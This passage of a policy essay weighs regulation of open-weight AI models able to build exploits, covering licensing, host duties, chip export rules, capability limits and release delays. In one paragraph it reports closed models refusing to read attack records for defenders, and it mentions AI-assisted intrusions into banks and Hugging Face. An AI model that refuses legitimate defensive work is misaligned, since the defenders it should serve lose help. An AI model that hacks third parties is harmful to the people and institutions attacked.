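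Requiring American developers to get a licence before publishing weights would raise a similar question about free speech. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can read the 700 billion numbers that make up a large model's weights in the same way. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks the answer is unclear and wants any licensing system to include protections for speech from the start.

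Congress has so far been more interested in competing with Chinese models than in restricting developers. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced on 1 September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of adversaries' models, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and dislikes the bill, but The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes its aims the same way. Another bill, introduced after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026), but not copies that people have downloaded.

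In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party criticised American companies for using Chinese open-weight models. The companies chose these models because they were cheap and easy to adapt. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which used such models for jobs such as customer assistance and coding.

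The report's own example of an attack shows that changing those companies' habits would do little for security. In late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source testing tool and a DeepSeek model. The attacker would have had access to both even if no American company had used a Chinese model.

Any bill the outgoing Congress hasn't passed expires when its term ends in early January, and Democrats then take control of both houses. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Strong legislation has become much more likely, according to the newsletter Transformer, though President Trump would still have to sign it. A new law could subject open models to the same review as closed ones. The review would affect a Chinese developer only if failing it meant losing something, such as American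 hosting.

### Duties on hosts and cloud companies

The Trump administration has reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If Hugging Face and the big cloud companies dropped GLM-5.3, casual users would have more trouble finding it, but criminals could still get it from a Chinese site or from each other. People who obey the law would lose access first, including defenders who run such models to investigate attacks.

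A narrower rule would put duties on anyone who runs a model for others, without restricting downloads. It could require a cloud company that offers a ready-made exploit-builder to identify its customers, keep records and cut off anyone who attacks third parties. An unfiltered host such as Venice.ai would have to change its business or move abroad.

An attacker who rents an empty server and installs the model is harder to catch. A compressed copy of GLM-5.3 fits on five AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Cloud companies routinely rent out servers with eight, so they can't tell from the size of an order what the customer will do with it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report large training runs, but it had not finished the rule when President Biden left office. Identity checks would help the police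 trace a careless attacker but would do little against the thieves who already work from stolen accounts.

According to an undated article in Just Security, identity checks would defeat the purpose of open models. This is true of checks on downloads, because a model is no longer open-weight if its developer vets everyone who downloads it. It is much less true of checks on renting computers, because people could still run the model on their own machines.

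Cloud companies also matter because Chinese developers rent computing power abroad. Since 19 November, the United States has required a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to stop those companies from training advanced models on American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence because buyers there might pass them on.

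This is the American measure most likely to delay a future open-weight model, but the delay could take a long time to appear. Chinese companies can keep improving their existing base models with the chips they already have, and they are also moving to Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out this spring, according to Sharma, though running a model is much easier than training one.

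### Making systems harder to attack

Rules about the security of ordinary products work regardless of which model an attacker uses. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From December 2027 they will also have to provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

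The law exempts most volunteers who maintain free software. This is reasonable, because they can't afford lawyers, but it means the law won't reduce their long backlog of unfixed flaws. The law also leaves medical devices to separate legislation, so it doesn't help secure hospital scanners that can rarely go offline. Governments would have to pay for some of this security work themselves.

### Who would have to join a common limit

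Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that gives the actual next token a probability of one in eight, on a geometric average, has a perplexity of 8.

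Perplexity would be a bad measure of hacking skill. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so a limit on the base model's perplexity would apply equally to both, even though GLM-5.3 is much better at building exploits. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected more generally on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 learned to build exploits through that sort of training.

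Which developers join matters even more. If only the closed developers stopped at a limit, open-weight developers would reach it some months later and could then exceed it. A limit would affect open-weight hacking models only if Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba joined, along with Western publishers such as Meta and Mistral.

In the earlier example, eight developers each had a 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model. Suppose three are American, four Chinese and one French. An American ban that worked perfectly would lower the chance that at least one of them publishes such a model from 57% to 41%. An equally effective Chinese ban would lower it to 34%, and both bans together would lower it to 10%. The real difference between the effects of the American and Chinese bans is probably larger, because Chinese developers currently publish most of the strongest open models.

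Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The talks would at least include the home government of every developer named above, since China, the United States and France are all G20 members.

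But G20 declarations need consensus and don't bind anyone, and an agreement on human control could leave out open weights. Such an agreement would affect models that can hack if its "independent checks" tested whether a model could build exploits before its developer published the weights, and if China and the United States each made that test compulsory at home. North Korea and Iran could stay out without undermining the agreement, since neither publishes leading models, and they would have to wait longer for one they could download.

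### Is it worth slowing the next release?

Opponents of restrictions point out that governments can't recall published weights. The journalist Tony Peng, quoted in an essay in Tech Policy Press, says people share the weights worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. A ban would also have left Hugging Face's investigators with only closed models, which refused to read the attack records.

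A rule that binds only developers who already restrain themselves can also make the imbalance worse. The clearest case is June's order, which took a monitored model away from its users but did not affect unmonitored models.

Supporters of restrictions reply that each release is a new decision. Nobody can recall GLM-5.3, but its successor isn't public yet. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Tech Policy Press essay argues that reviews need to come with a ban on models that fail them, and that developers should include safeguards even though they are easy to remove. Even a Just Security article that doubts export controls can decide who leads in AI accepts that they may buy time.

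How much that time helps depends on who has to use it. The 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights were five days too short for the 148-day repair in the earlier example. Another 90 days would have protected users from every flaw that took that long to repair and was found in the first 12 weeks. That is a large gain for software whose makers respond to reports.

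It would help volunteer projects far less. At this autumn's pace, they would have made roughly 300 more fixes in another three months, enough to resolve 7% of the Anthropic reports still waiting in November.

The fact that released models cannot be recalled is therefore a good reason not to try to ban GLM-5.3, but a poor reason not to delay a stronger model. A delay would also probably hurt defenders less than a ban. They would keep every model already public, including the one Hugging Face used, and could get early access to the new one. Some would still be worse off, especially researchers in countries that the developer's vetting scheme covers poorly.

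A delay would still leave some developers restrained and others unrestrained unless China took part. If the United States alone imposed a 90-day wait, Amazon and Meta would have to wait while attackers downloaded the next model from Z.ai or DeepSeek. China could impose a more effective delay on its own, but its companies would lose some of the foreign users they have gained by releasing open weights. Beijing's reason to accept that loss would be to protect its own networks, because a criminal can use a Chinese model to attack a Chinese bank as easily as a Korean one.
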